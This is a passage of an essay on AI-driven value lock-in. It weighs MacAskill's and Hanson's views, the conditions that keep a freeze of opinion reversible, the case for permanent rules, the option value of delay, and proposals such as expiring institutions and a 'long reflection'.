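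The argument is weakest where it moves from widely shared opinion to an institution that nobody can remove. Frozen opinion affects which values would become permanent, and it might reduce resistance, but it doesn't give anyone control of the world. A dictator with a loyal robot army could lock in values that hardly anyone else held. At present no single company or country controls AI. MacAskill replies that if AI makes progress explosive, a small lead could quickly become a decisive one. Hanson doubts that any power will pull ahead so suddenly. The likelihood of hard lock-in depends much more on who is right about this than on how assistants answer questions.

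### What keeps a freeze reversible

People can still reverse a freeze as long as:

- they can notice it
- alternatives survive
- someone has the power to change course
- the cost of changing doesn't keep rising

Today's AI systems do best on the third condition, because a developer can retrain a model and a regulator can order the developer to do so. They do worst on the first, because a belief that no longer responds to evidence feels the same to the person who holds it as a well-supported one. People are more likely to notice such a belief if alternatives survive. For example, a doctor who can also consult another textbook or a differently trained model can see when the sources disagree.

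A freeze that is easy to undo now may become too hard to undo later, as in Arthur's adoption model. If a government trained its civil service, courts and police to depend on one AI, replacing that AI after thirty years might mean rebuilding all three at once.

A freeze is hard when the third condition fails, but a soft freeze can last just as long if nobody ever tries to end it. This is why MacAskill rejects defining lock-in by whether escape is possible. In some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change society but never will. Finnveden and colleagues instead say that a feature is locked in once uncertainty about its long-run outcome has fallen sharply. Their definition suits forecasting, but the distinction between soft and hard freezes is more useful for working out what a remedy must do, since ending a hard freeze would take an outside force. A world government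 might face no such force, although Hanson expects that even it would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

### Should anything be permanent?

Some lock-in seems desirable. Hardly anyone wants each generation to reconsider whether to allow slavery, and a lasting ban would prevent enormous suffering if opinion ever shifted back in its favor. Permanent protection for free speech would also help to keep other beliefs open to revision. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", in which some institutions and ideas may have to be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

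A permanent rule also preserves its mistakes. The amendment that abolished slavery in the United States in 1865 made an exception for the punishment of crime, and many Americans now want to remove that exception. An AI that enforced the 1865 text forever would enforce the exception too. It would also have to decide whether the word "slavery" covered cases the drafters never considered, such as owning an AI system that might be conscious.

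A ban that is very hard to repeal but easy to strengthen would avoid part of this problem. The drafters would still have to define what counts as strengthening, and people would then dispute that definition. The case for permanence is strongest for rules that protect people's ability to object, because those rules help later generations find mistakes in the other rules.

MacAskill would prefer to remove the risk of value lock-in. If lock-in is unavoidable, he wants the values to be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory", in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023). The review criticizes him for paying too little attention to conscience and for a kind of political obtuseness. That seems fair, since many religious believers would not consider an order neutral if it treated their faith as one hypothesis among many.

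### Buying time

If nobody knows which values deserve to last, one response is to delay choosing. In 1974 the economists Arrow and Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, keeping the option to decide later is valuable in itself, as *Metis AI* (2026) explains. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for values: learning more about what one values never makes the expected outcome worse, as long as one gives up almost nothing to learn it.

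Suppose a world assembly must choose between two permanent constitutions. One is worth 100, the other is worth nothing, and nobody can tell which is which. Choosing now is worth 50 on average. If a generation of debate would raise the chance of choosing correctly to 80%, waiting is worth 80 minus any loss from the delay, so the assembly should wait if that loss is below 30. But if AI mediation has frozen opinion, the debate will leave the chance at 50%, and the assembly will gain nothing by waiting. Delay is valuable only while people are still learning, so keeping beliefs responsive to evidence has to take priority over delaying the choice.

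Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, lists ways to delay irreversible choices. New laws and institutions could expire unless legislators renewed them, perhaps every 20 years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, is a modern precedent. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill would also postpone claims to resources in space, because whoever took them first might never lose them. To keep any one group from seizing power, he suggests that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that developers train it to refuse to help with coups.

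Expiry dates can keep an institution from becoming permanent even if legislators usually renew it. An institution with a 10% chance of lapsing at each 20-year review has only about a 0.5% chance of lasting a millennium. But that 10% depends on legislators who might vote against renewal. If they all consult assistants that recommend renewal, the review becomes a formality.

Slowing AI development would postpone many of these choices, but a country that slowed down alone could fall behind. MacAskill is somewhat hopeful because leaders in both the United States and China have reason to fear an economy that doubles every six months, and neither could easily hide a sudden acceleration from the other.

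The most ambitious proposal is the "long reflection", a stable period, perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity would debate its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson objects that any power strong enough to enforce such a period could lock in its own values instead. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes a broader goal, a society that keeps many futures possible without having chosen one. But MacAskill still wants this society to be hard to overturn, so Hanson's objection applies to some extent too.

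*For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted reflection could eventually achieve more in a few years than people could in a thousand. But the AIs might start from the opinions of their own time and never get far from them. Researchers could test this with a language model like talkie, but trained only on text from before the Quakers banned slaveholding. If copies of the model debated slavery at length and came to reject it, that would be some evidence that an AI can reason its way out of the consensus in its training data, provided no later text had leaked in.
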